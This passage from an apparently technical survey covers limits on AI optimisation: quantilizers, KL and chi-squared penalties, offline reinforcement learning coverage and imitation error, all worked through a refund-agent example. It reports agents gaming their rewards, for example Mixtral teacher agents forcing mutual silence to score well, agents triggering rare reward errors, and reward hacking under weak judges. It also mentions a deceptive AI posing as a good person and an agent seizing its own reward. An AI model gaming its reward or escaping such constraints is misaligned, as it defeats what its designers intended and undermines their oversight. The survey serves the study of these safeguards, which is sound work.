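If the refund agent quantilizes each request separately, the limits multiply. At q = 0.1, it refuses a damaged-goods claim ten times as often as staff would. It refuses three in a row 1,000 times as often, or about once in 8,000 sets of three instead of once in 8 million. This matters if the harm depends on the combination, for instance if three refusals over the same faulty batch bring in a regulator. If the harms from separate refusals simply add up, the expected total still rises at most tenfold.

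An agent that chooses a whole policy avoids this multiplication. It could rank full days of decisions by total utility and sample once from the top tenth of what staff might do. Expected harm of any kind, including harm from combinations of decisions, then rises at most tenfold. The gain also shrinks, because lucky and unlucky cases average out over a day. With 20 damaged-goods claims a day, the agent would keep about $6 per claim, by a normal approximation, compared with $16.25 if it quantilized each claim separately.

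A compromise exists for Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. It assumes that hidden penalties attach to individual states and add up over time. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time, discounted for delay, that policy π spends in state s, and let Z_σ(s) be the same share for the reference policy. The *quantilal* policy maximises

(expected reward under Z_π) − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

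where η is the largest expected hidden penalty under the reference policy. The ratio corresponds to 1/q. If the agent visits some state ten times as often as the reference policy does, its worst-case penalty is 10η. For a known, finite environment, an algorithm can find such a policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

If the agent visits a state that the reference policy never reaches, the ratio is infinite, so the rule about undemonstrated actions extends to states. However, Z_σ depends on which states the reference policy would reach in the real environment, whether or not the log records them. Staff would have received the heater email too, so the formula doesn't rule out that state. It restricts the agent's reply only through the states that follow, such as one in which a customer keeps using a dangerous heater.

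*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier sequential version for settings where some states display a false reward. The agent chooses at random among states whose displayed reward exceeds a threshold. If one of twenty such states displays a false reward, the agent chooses it one time in twenty, while an ordinary agent would always head for it if its displayed reward were the highest. However, the quantilizing agent may spend much of its time travelling between high-reward states.

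### The reference distribution in an unseen state

All these guarantees compare the agent with a reference distribution. Under the raw log, D(a) = 0 for every response to the recalled heater, so none has a worst-case guarantee.

A fitted model avoids zero probabilities. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a standard language model gives some probability to every permitted sequence of words, so almost nothing falls outside its support. This removes the unlimited loss in theory, but the quantilizer's probability for each action is now capped at 1/q times a probability that the model extrapolated to this state without demonstrations from it.

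Suppose again that the model gives refusal a probability of one third, though no member of staff would refuse. Refusal keeps the most money, so it fills the top third of the distribution, and a quantilizer with any q up to one third refuses every time. At q = 0.5 it refuses two thirds of the time. At q = 1, where the agent only imitates the model, it still refuses a third of the time, so no choice of q eliminates these refusals.

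If the model overstates the staff's probability of some action by a factor M, the quantilizer can make that action up to M/q times as likely as staff would. For common responses to damaged goods, M should be close to one. For the heater, the log sets no limit on M. Keeping refusals to 1% at q = 0.1 would require the model to assign refusal a probability of no more than 0.1%, and whether a log can justify an estimate that low depends on its coverage. The same weakness affects KL penalties, which Cohen and colleagues describe as closely related to quantilizing.

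### Objections and replies

The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to a good generative model. Designers could train a model on human writing and ask it for the plan of a good and extremely capable person. Quantilizing then means drawing many plans and keeping the best. At q = 0.01, this takes about 100 draws and provides fewer than seven bits of selection, which a larger model might provide with less compute.

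In the discussion below the essay, one commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than optimisers that don't start from a human distribution, in cases where that distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. Designers could also reduce the computation needed at run time by training a second model on the filtered outputs. The reply is convincing for the refund agent on familiar requests, where q = 0.225 was enough. It doesn't help with tasks that people almost never accomplish, because the agent needs a very small q to accomplish them.

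The essay's other objection is that a small q is dangerous because the rarest and highest-scoring plans may come from the model imitating someone much more capable than any real demonstrator, or a deceptive AI posing as a good person. Another commenter suggests feeding the agent's better outputs back into training, so that the work it imitates gradually improves. But if each round keeps the top half, ten rounds can make a plan up to 1,024 times as likely as it was under the original distribution, so the guarantee weakens just as it would with a single small q.

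Carey's theorem requires a limit on the average hidden cost under the reference policy and a limit on hidden benefits. It doesn't require an upper limit on each action's hidden cost, although one comment says the guarantee fails without one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting q further seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make any successor it creates a quantilizer too. MIRI replies that if people rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser, the reference distribution makes this rare for the agent too. This reply works for a clerk's job, but it is much weaker for an agent whose demonstrators routinely write software or set up other agents, because handing work to an optimiser is then ordinary behaviour.

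## Penalising distance from a reference policy

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. A KL penalty has no such limit: the agent may raise the probability of anything the reference policy might do, but it pays for the overall departure. It maximises

E_π[r(a)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the agent's policy, π_ref is the reference policy and r is the reward. The KL divergence is

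KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))

Its unit is the nat, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward.

The penalty is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns which responses people prefer and a language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a language model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Designers therefore penalise distance from a reference, often the same language model after training to imitate demonstrations. Training usually applies the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word) and gives the reward at the end of the response.

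### How the penalty reweights the reference policy

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each action starts from its reference probability and gains a factor of e, about 2.7, for every β of reward. For the damaged-goods claims, with $40 kept by refusing and $15 by sending a replacement, the formula gives these policies:

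| Price of a nat (β) | Full refund | Replacement | Refusal | Money kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77.5% | 22% | 0.5% | $3.50 | 0 |
| $20 | 60.7% | 36.5% | 2.9% | $6.62 | 0.09 nats |
| $10 | 38.1% | 48.5% | 13.4% | $12.64 | 0.55 nats |
| $5 | 3.9% | 22.0% | 74.2% | $32.96 | 3.59 nats |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 kept $16.25 per claim and refused 5% of claims. The KL-penalised agent at $10 a nat kept less money and refused more than twice as often, because exponential weights favour the most extreme action. It was 27 times as likely to refuse a claim as staff were.

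If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the penalised policy does too, however large the reward. Staff never offered a partial refund for damaged goods, so with the raw log as the reference, giving that offer any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. A fitted language model rarely rules out a response completely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small, but the penalty is then still finite, and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

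### What a budget of nats buys

Designers can also cap the total KL divergence instead of penalising it. If the reference policy gives some course of action probability p, making it certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A cap of 10 nats therefore lets the agent make certain any course of action with a probability of at least 1 in e¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A cap of 20 nats lowers that threshold to about 1 in 485 million. Even when the cap rules out certainty, the agent can still reach a high probability, such as raising a one-in-a-million course of action to about 76% with 10 nats.

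The penalty for a sequence of actions depends on how the reference policy relates the steps. Suppose the refund agent refuses twenty damaged-goods claims in a row. If the reference policy treats the claims as independent, each refusal adds ln 200 = 5.3 nats, for a total of 106. But a fitted model may have learned that staff behave consistently, and may assign a probability of 1 in 20,000 to their having switched to refusing everything. The total penalty is then at most 9.9 nats. After a few refusals, the model assigns a high probability to further refusals, so later ones add almost nothing.

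### Close to the model, far from the demonstrator

Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to a model of the demonstrator doesn't keep the agent close to the demonstrator. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. KL divergence doesn't obey it. Suppose staff never delete a customer's account, but the fitted model gives deletion a probability of 1%. The divergence of staff from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but also deletes accounts with a probability of 1%, so its divergence from the staff is infinite. Designers care about the agent's divergence from the staff, but fitting the model limits only the staff's divergence from the model, and the penalty limits only the agent's divergence from the model.

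Their main theorem describes how an agent could exploit this gap after something new happens. It concerns an idealised imitator that considers every program that could have produced the demonstrations. Each program of n bits starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it sees more actions.

Take any program in the mixture that predicts the staff well. It has a twin that behaves identically until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on pursues reward as effectively as possible. The twin needs only Δ extra bits of code, where

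Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the agent's utility function, E is the event, v is the reward the twin aims for and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions.

The twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until E happens the two make the same predictions, so no demonstration can count against the twin. When E does happen, twins therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator must give the reward-seeking behaviour at least that share of its probability. The agent can adopt this behaviour for the rest of its life at a cost of at most Δ·ln 2 nats. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2, which gives a looser bound.)

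The heater recall is an event of this kind, since it can be described briefly as "the first message about a recall". The twins change their behaviour for good, so a single penalty covers every later request as well as the one about the heater. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because a capable agent could get it only by taking control of its own reward. For the shop, near-maximal reward might just mean refusing everyone.

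The theorem doesn't show that a 10-nat budget would fail, because 10 nats allow only 14 extra bits of code, and a search procedure needs far more than that in any ordinary programming language. But a small allowance at each step can add up to a large total. If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the switch adds at most 693 nats of divergence. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per request, at 500 requests a day, accumulates that allowance in 139 days, and it uses none of it if it copies the reference in the meantime. For this reason Cohen and colleagues advise designers to track the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

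### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound. More demonstrations help only because, as simple events occur, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time.

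The proof gets its unprecedented events from the passage of time. The millionth request, for example, is unprecedented when it arrives, and "the millionth request" is hardly longer to describe than "the thousandth". There is always a later round number with a short description, but it may be too far off for an agent with a short working life to reach. The result is most worrying for agents that run for a long time and lose little by waiting.

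Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. A limit of 0.1 would let the agent move ten percentage points of probability from full refunds to refusals, or to something staff never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the reference copies the demonstrator perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

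### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. One copy played a student in a written conversation. The agent played the teacher, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply sounded. Unmodified Mixtral was also the reference policy. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

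They first tried the usual per-token penalty with a fixed weight, but could not find a weight that worked. With a low weight, the agent ignored the penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy, and with a high weight it never began to improve. They then built a policy network whose total distance from the reference policy over a conversation could not exceed a set limit, and trained agents with limits of 10 or 20 nats.

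The agents learned to say nothing because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence uses few tokens, so more replies fit into the conversation. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early on to establish mutual silence, and continuing the silence then used little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more turns. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small to change the spacing or force silence every time, but it used almost all of that budget moving toward the same behaviour.

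GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the reference model to the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons, the reference model to the 20-nat agents in 88.7%, and the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat agents in 82.3%. When the conversations were twice as long and the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20 nats.

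Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat agents stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but were more than 10 nats from the people who wrote its training data. This would be an example of KL divergence violating the triangle inequality, although nobody measured how often such conversations occur in the data.

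The experiment is narrower than the theorem. The theorem's idealised imitator cannot run on any computer, and Mixtral resembles it only in being trained to predict well. The conversation didn't depend on an unprecedented event. The theorem also requires the agent's strategy to be simple because it is optimal. Silence was probably optimal for this reward, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not why it was simple. They did confirm that an agent can incur a one-time penalty to push a language model into a simple pattern, then stay there with little further penalty. As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree.

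### When the reference policy is too sure

An idealised imitator stays uncertain where it has no evidence, but a fitted neural network can become more certain there. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots whose reference policy gives a mean action and a variance in each state. It reports that the variance collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations.

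For two such Gaussian policies the divergence is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the reference's mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ are the agent's. Suppose the means differ by 0.5 and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1. If σ₀ is also 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. If σ₀ falls to 0.01, it is about 1,300. The penalty then overwhelms the reward and drags the agent towards a guess that no demonstration supports.

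Rudner and colleagues confirmed that the variance was responsible by taking a reference policy that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and reducing its variance while keeping its mean actions fixed. The penalties and training gradients exploded, and the agent learned poorly. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the penalty still pulled the agent towards bad actions in unfamiliar states. Combining several networks did not fully prevent the collapse either.

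Their solution was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they gave every reference policy the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. Agents trained with neural-network variances reached at most 20% success, while those trained with the Gaussian process variance reached nearly 100%. The Gaussian process made training slower, with each round taking 47 seconds instead of 12 on a running task with 15,000 data points.

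A wide reference policy suits a simulated robot, which can explore and learn from its falls under a reward its designers trust. It suits the heater request less well. Suppose the heater costs $30, the penalty is $10 per nat and the model again gives refusal a probability of one third. The agent then refuses 91% of the time. If the model instead gave refusal a probability of 99.9% because the purchase was fourteen months old, an agent with good reason to do something else would incur a penalty of 6.9 nats, or $69, for doing so with certainty. With better calibration, the designers can see that the model can't predict what staff would do, but the penalty can't supply that information.

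### Rare, enormous errors in the reward

A KL penalty can also fail with a perfect reference policy if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is what the designers want and X is error. They ask how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

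Suppose that under the reference policy a reward above t has probability 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. An agent can add at least 10 to its average reward by making rewards above 1,000 occur 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then about 0.08 nats. Making rewards above a million occur once in 100,000 cases gives the same minimum gain with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. By targeting rarer, higher rewards, the agent can raise its average by any amount while keeping the divergence close to zero. If the probability were e^(−t), the same two strategies would each require a divergence of about 10 nats.

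In the shop, an accounting fault might occasionally credit a refund as a million-dollar gain. An agent that triggered the fault now and then would earn a vast reward while treating nearly every customer as staff do, but it would be no more useful than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little strong, since a tiny divergence also limits the harm unless true utility has a heavy tail of disasters. Capping the reward for each request at the price of the item would prevent this, but caps can mislead where extreme results are real, as in share trading.

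Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises utility without limit if the reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only ones that would move the policy far from the reference. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have moved it about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

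The assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of response quality is less well supported. A 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality falls when training optimises a learned reward too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are linked, with the most overrated responses also tending to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well RLHF has worked.

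### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a), so it grows slowly as an action becomes much more likely than it was under the reference policy. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If the new policy always takes an action that the reference policy takes once in 22,000 times, the KL divergence is about 10 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000.

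*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty alone lets an action become up to roughly exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference. With the added term, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, that is about 11 instead of 22,000.

They illustrate the difference with a choice among four actions. In one version, the reference policy takes a safe action worth 0.5 half the time. It takes each of two rare actions 5% of the time, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and otherwise takes a fourth action that is also worth 0. The log contains neither rare action, so the learned reward may swap their values. At β = 0.1, an agent with the KL penalty takes the worthless rare action 94% of the time. With the added term, the agent takes that action 26% of the time and the safe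 one 72%. The true average reward is 0.36 with the added term, about 0.03 with the KL penalty alone, and 0.30 for the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues also trained a small language model to summarise posts, and compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which builds the KL penalty into training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Under a standard setting the methods performed about equally, with their method winning 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO winning 55.8%. With a tenth of the regularisation and four passes through the data, their method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The main benefit of their method is that a badly chosen β harms performance less.

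Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the chi-squared penalty to the states an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. They assume that the proxy reward, the one used in training, has a correlation of r with the true reward under the reference policy. They then prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

with each improvement in standard deviations. With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of a third. With χ² = 4 the guarantee allows a loss of one standard deviation.

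Penalising differences in the states a policy reaches, not only in its actions, matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step kept its actions close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The reference policy's true score was −72.6 (in thousands). Training without a penalty scored −599, a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, and a chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −47.6. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on states also did better than penalties on actions in traffic, pandemic and gridworld simulations, though KL beat chi-squared in the pandemic one. These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers would struggle to find without knowing the true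 reward.

A stronger penalty helps in an unseen state only to the extent that the reference policy is right there. In the $30 heater example, adding the chi-squared term at the same β reduces refusals from 91% to 68%, which is still twice the model's own rate.

### Whether current training keeps the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL regularisation, but practice in 2026 is more varied. RLHF typically still includes the penalty, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and so does the safety-training method in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026). Some reasoning training is moving away from it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the penalty comes from RLHF, where the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses. It argues that reasoning training may not need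 the penalty, and that removing it saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model. Removing it is reasonable when a program can check the answer, since the check doesn't become less accurate as the model moves away from its starting point, but riskier when the model can pass the check without doing the task.

Even then, a policy trained without the penalty can lose valid strategies. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it collapses onto whichever ones were most likely at the start. However, keeping the penalty may not prevent the policy from exploiting the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model was trained on a weaker judge's scores with KL weights from 0 to 0.1, and evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

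According to *ARMOR* (2026), one explanation is that the penalty is large when a model gives responses that are unlikely under the reference, but small when it abandons good ones. The model can therefore end up relying on a few shortcuts that the reference already allowed. At a very high weight (β = 1.0), the penalty discourages every kind of change.

*ARMOR* also uses the best model so far as the reference in part of its training, which it describes as realistic for long runs. This stabilises each round but lets the policy move further from the original demonstrations. Two rounds of refund training at $10 a nat, with the first round's policy as the reference for the second, produce the same policy as a single round at $5 a nat. Refusals of damaged-goods claims rise from 13.4% after the first round to 74.2% after the second.

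## How much the demonstrations must cover

All these constraints rely on the log. Whether the shop's 10,000 refund decisions are enough depends on which states and actions they include, and on whether the agent pursues reward or only imitates.

### Covering one good policy or all of them

Theorists of offline reinforcement learning measure coverage with the *concentrability coefficient*. Let d_π(s,a) be the share of its time, discounted for delay, that a target policy π spends taking action a in state s. Let μ(s,a) be how often that pair occurs in the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

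C_π = max over all s and a of d_π(s,a)/μ(s,a)

The single-policy concentrability coefficient equals 1 if the target policy produced the data, and is infinite if that policy visits even one state-action pair that the data never contain.

Suppose the shop's replies don't affect which damaged-goods claims come in. For a policy that always gives the same reply, the coefficient is then one divided by that reply's share of the log:

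| The policy always gives | Share of the log | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| a full refund | 77.5% | 1.3 |
| a replacement | 22% | 4.5 |
| a refusal | 0.5% | 200 |
| a partial refund | 0% | infinite |

Many guarantees for offline learning require a limit on the coefficient of every possible policy. Staff at the shop never offered partial refunds, so its log fails this requirement even if nobody thinks such refunds are a good idea. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a pessimistic learner that needs the data to cover only one good policy. If replacements are the best reply, the relevant coefficient is 4.5.

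A simple example shows why pessimism helps. One action always earns 0.5, and the demonstrators nearly always took it. Each of the other actions earns 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.25. If one of these worse actions appears in the log only once and happened to earn 1, a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the log will choose it. A larger log doesn't reliably prevent this, because some actions may still be rare in it.

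The pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty of √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n)) from each action's average, where n is the number of times the action appears, A is the number of actions and δ is an accepted chance of error. With four actions and δ = 1/10,000, the penalty is about 2.4 for an action seen once and 0.025 for one seen 9,000 times. The lucky action's score drops from 1 to −1.4, while the familiar action's drops only to 0.475.

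The learner's shortfall from the best action then shrinks roughly as √(C/N), where N is the number of records. If the best action appears a quarter as often, the log must be four times as large to give the same guarantee. With S types of request, the bound is roughly

√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N

The S/N term accounts for types whose best reply never appeared in the log. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this term is 0.01 with 100 types, 10,000 records and rewards between 0 and 1. A coefficient of 2 adds another 0.1. Records from a near-optimal demonstrator are therefore much more useful than the same number from a mixed group.

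Imitation can do better still if there is only one type of request and the best action makes up more than half the log. The probability that copying the most common action fails then shrinks exponentially as the log grows. But if full refunds are the most common reply to damaged goods and replacements are the best one, an agent that copies the most common reply will keep giving full refunds however much data it has.

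In Jeen's experiments with agents that had to handle new tasks without practice, the advantage of conservative (pessimistic) methods over an ordinary one grew as the dataset shrank.

In these theorems, μ describes the process that generated the data, not the particular log. Suppose one request in 20,000 concerns a recall. A log of 10,000 decisions then has a 61% chance of containing no recalls. The coefficient can still be finite, and the S/N term accounts for the possibility that the log misses recalls by chance. If the shop began selling electrical goods only after the recording ended, recalls have zero probability under μ. The coefficient is then infinite for every policy, because every policy must respond to the heater email in some way.

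### Why good coverage may not be enough

Even a small coefficient doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from a log of reasonable size. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) construct a problem where the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. The learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right, but it still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

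In their problem, the agent chooses once between a safe option, worth as much as a 3/8 chance of a prize, and a risky one. The risky option leads to one of many "planted" intermediate states, each of which leads to the prize with probability α. In one version, half of the intermediate states are planted and α is 1/4, so the agent should choose the safe option. In the other, a quarter are planted and α is 1/2, so the agent should choose the risky option.

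The data include all the intermediate states equally, although no policy can reach the unplanted ones. One eighth of the records from the intermediate states end in the prize in both versions, and each of the other outcomes is also equally common in both. A learner can tell the versions apart only if it sees some states more than once, which rarely happens when there are very many states.

The paper calls this problem "over-coverage", because the irrelevant states hide the information in the relevant ones. A similar result holds for data that real policies collected, where the necessary number of records grows either with the number of states, or exponentially with the coefficient or the planning horizon. A shop that adds another retailer's cases to its log could therefore improve its measured coverage but make learning harder.

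These worst cases depend on chance in the environment. If every action had one certain outcome, the same conditions would be enough. When outcomes are uncertain, theorists often assume *Bellman completeness*, which means applying the usual value update to any candidate value function produces another candidate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that a richer class of functions can violate this assumption more severely, so a larger neural network may not fix the problem.

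### How imitation errors grow with the length of a task

An imitator doesn't need to estimate values, but its mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a robot copies a demonstrator for T steps, and in the states the demonstrator visits it picks a wrong action with probability ε. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short argument for what may follow. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the robot is lost from then on, it gets the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. The expected number of errors is therefore

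Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ T²ε, summing over t from 1 to T

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 errors and the exact sum is 4.9. Testing on the demonstrator's own states would give an estimate of only 0.1. Doubling the task length would raise the bound to 40.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show when the robot's extra cost grows only linearly. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The robot's extra cost is then at most uTε. If the demonstrator could recover at once, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1.

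However, ε now means the error rate in the states that the robot itself visits. A car trained only on good driving may make few errors in the middle of the lane and many at the edge of the road. The fact that mistakes are recoverable helps the car only if it has learned how to recover. This problem doesn't arise in a single refund decision, which takes one step, but it could in a dispute that runs to twenty messages.

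Whether the loss must grow quadratically with the number of steps, T, depends on which policies the demonstrator may follow. Rajaraman and colleagues let the demonstrator use a separate, unrelated rule at each step. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state and step, an imitator that copies every recorded choice can go wrong only in states missing from the log at that step. With S states and N recorded runs, the expected probability that the demonstrator visits such a state at a given step is at most about S/N, so the imitator's expected loss is at most about ST²/N.

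With S = 50 states, T = 100 steps and N = 10,000 runs, the loss is about ST²/N, or 50 out of a possible 100, ignoring constants. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even by questioning the demonstrator during N practice runs, unless it knows how each action changes the state. With that knowledge, a learner can reduce the loss to about ST^1.5/N, or 5 in this example, because it can correct its course after a mistake.

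Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtain a better result for policies that share one set of parameters across all steps. What the robot learns at step 3 then also helps at step 80. They train with log loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalises a policy for giving demonstrated actions low probability. They also assume that the demonstrator's rule is among the candidate policies. If that rule involves no randomness, the loss is at most about

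R · ln|Π|/N

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With 50 states, four actions and the same rule at every step, the loss in the previous example drops from about 50 to 0.7, again ignoring constants.

The proof deals with whole runs instead of single steps. The robot's run and the demonstrator's are identical until they first disagree, so the probability of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. Training with log loss keeps this probability low without a separate error allowance for each step. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's normalised performance was no worse on longer tasks. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the guarantee is weaker and the number of runs required can again grow with the square of T.

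Both analyses rely on the imitator matching the demonstrator's actions exactly, which isn't realistic for a steering angle or a motor torque, since an imitator might estimate every value very accurately and still never match one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct tasks where the error in use over T steps is at least about 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 131 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200. The error grows this way even though the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably, and the system settles by itself after a disturbance.

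In these tasks, the learner can't tell from the logged data which of two physical systems the robot is controlling. The demonstrator's way of controlling one system would destabilise the other, so small errors grow. Doing nothing would be stable, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. The result covers any method that learns only from the logged data, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and any randomness in it is the same in every state.

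Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that use diffusion models to produce varied actions, can escape this construction. Both techniques reduced the growth of error in a simulation. If the system is unstable by itself, however, any method that learns only from demonstrations will have exponentially growing error in the worst case.

All three papers imply that a low error rate on the demonstrator's states isn't enough to predict how well a policy will do over a long task. They differ on how much worse performance can get because they make different assumptions about the policy and the actions. A language model uses one network to choose every token, so it comes closest to meeting the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, provided the network can represent what the demonstrators did. The warning from Simchowitz and colleagues is more relevant to a robot arm.

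### Estimating what the log has missed

The bounds allow for unseen states but don't give their frequency in a particular application. The Good-Turing rule, published in 1953, estimates that frequency. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

Suppose staff sort the 10,000 refund decisions into types, and 120 of them are each the only one of their type. The rule estimates that 120/10,000, or 1.2%, of new requests will be of an unseen type, which is six a day at 500 requests a day. If we removed each record in turn, the other 9,999 would lack its type in 120 cases, so a new request should be of an unseen type about as often.

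*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the rule's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points. An error of that size would put the true figure at two or ten requests a day, so the estimate is accurate enough to plan the shop's staffing.

The rule is less useful for very rare events. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can estimate the missing probability with a small relative error for every distribution. If every type in the shop's log occurred more than once, unseen types might still make up one request in 10,000 or one in a million.

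The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the rule to data with a measure of distance, where a request is unseen if no record lies within a chosen radius. The estimate is then the share of records with no neighbour within that radius. A tiny radius makes every email unique and the estimate 100%, while a very large one means the recalled heater counts as another late return and the estimate is close to zero. The designers need a radius small enough that requests within it call for the same reply.

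The rule assumes that new requests are independent draws from the same source as the log. Ross and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when an agent acts over several steps, because its actions affect what it observes next. The 1.2% covers only requests that reached staff, not the bank disputes that the agent's refusals might cause.

The assumption also fails when the world changes or when events arrive in clusters. One recall might bring 60 emails in a week, so the log would probably contain either none or dozens. Such events rarely appear in the log exactly once, so the Good-Turing rule can badly underestimate them.

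The shop can check for such changes by calculating what share of the last month's requests were of types absent from earlier months. If that share is well above the Good-Turing estimate from those earlier months, the designers shouldn't rely on the rule. But checking staff records can't reveal states that only the agent would cause.

### Ways to widen coverage

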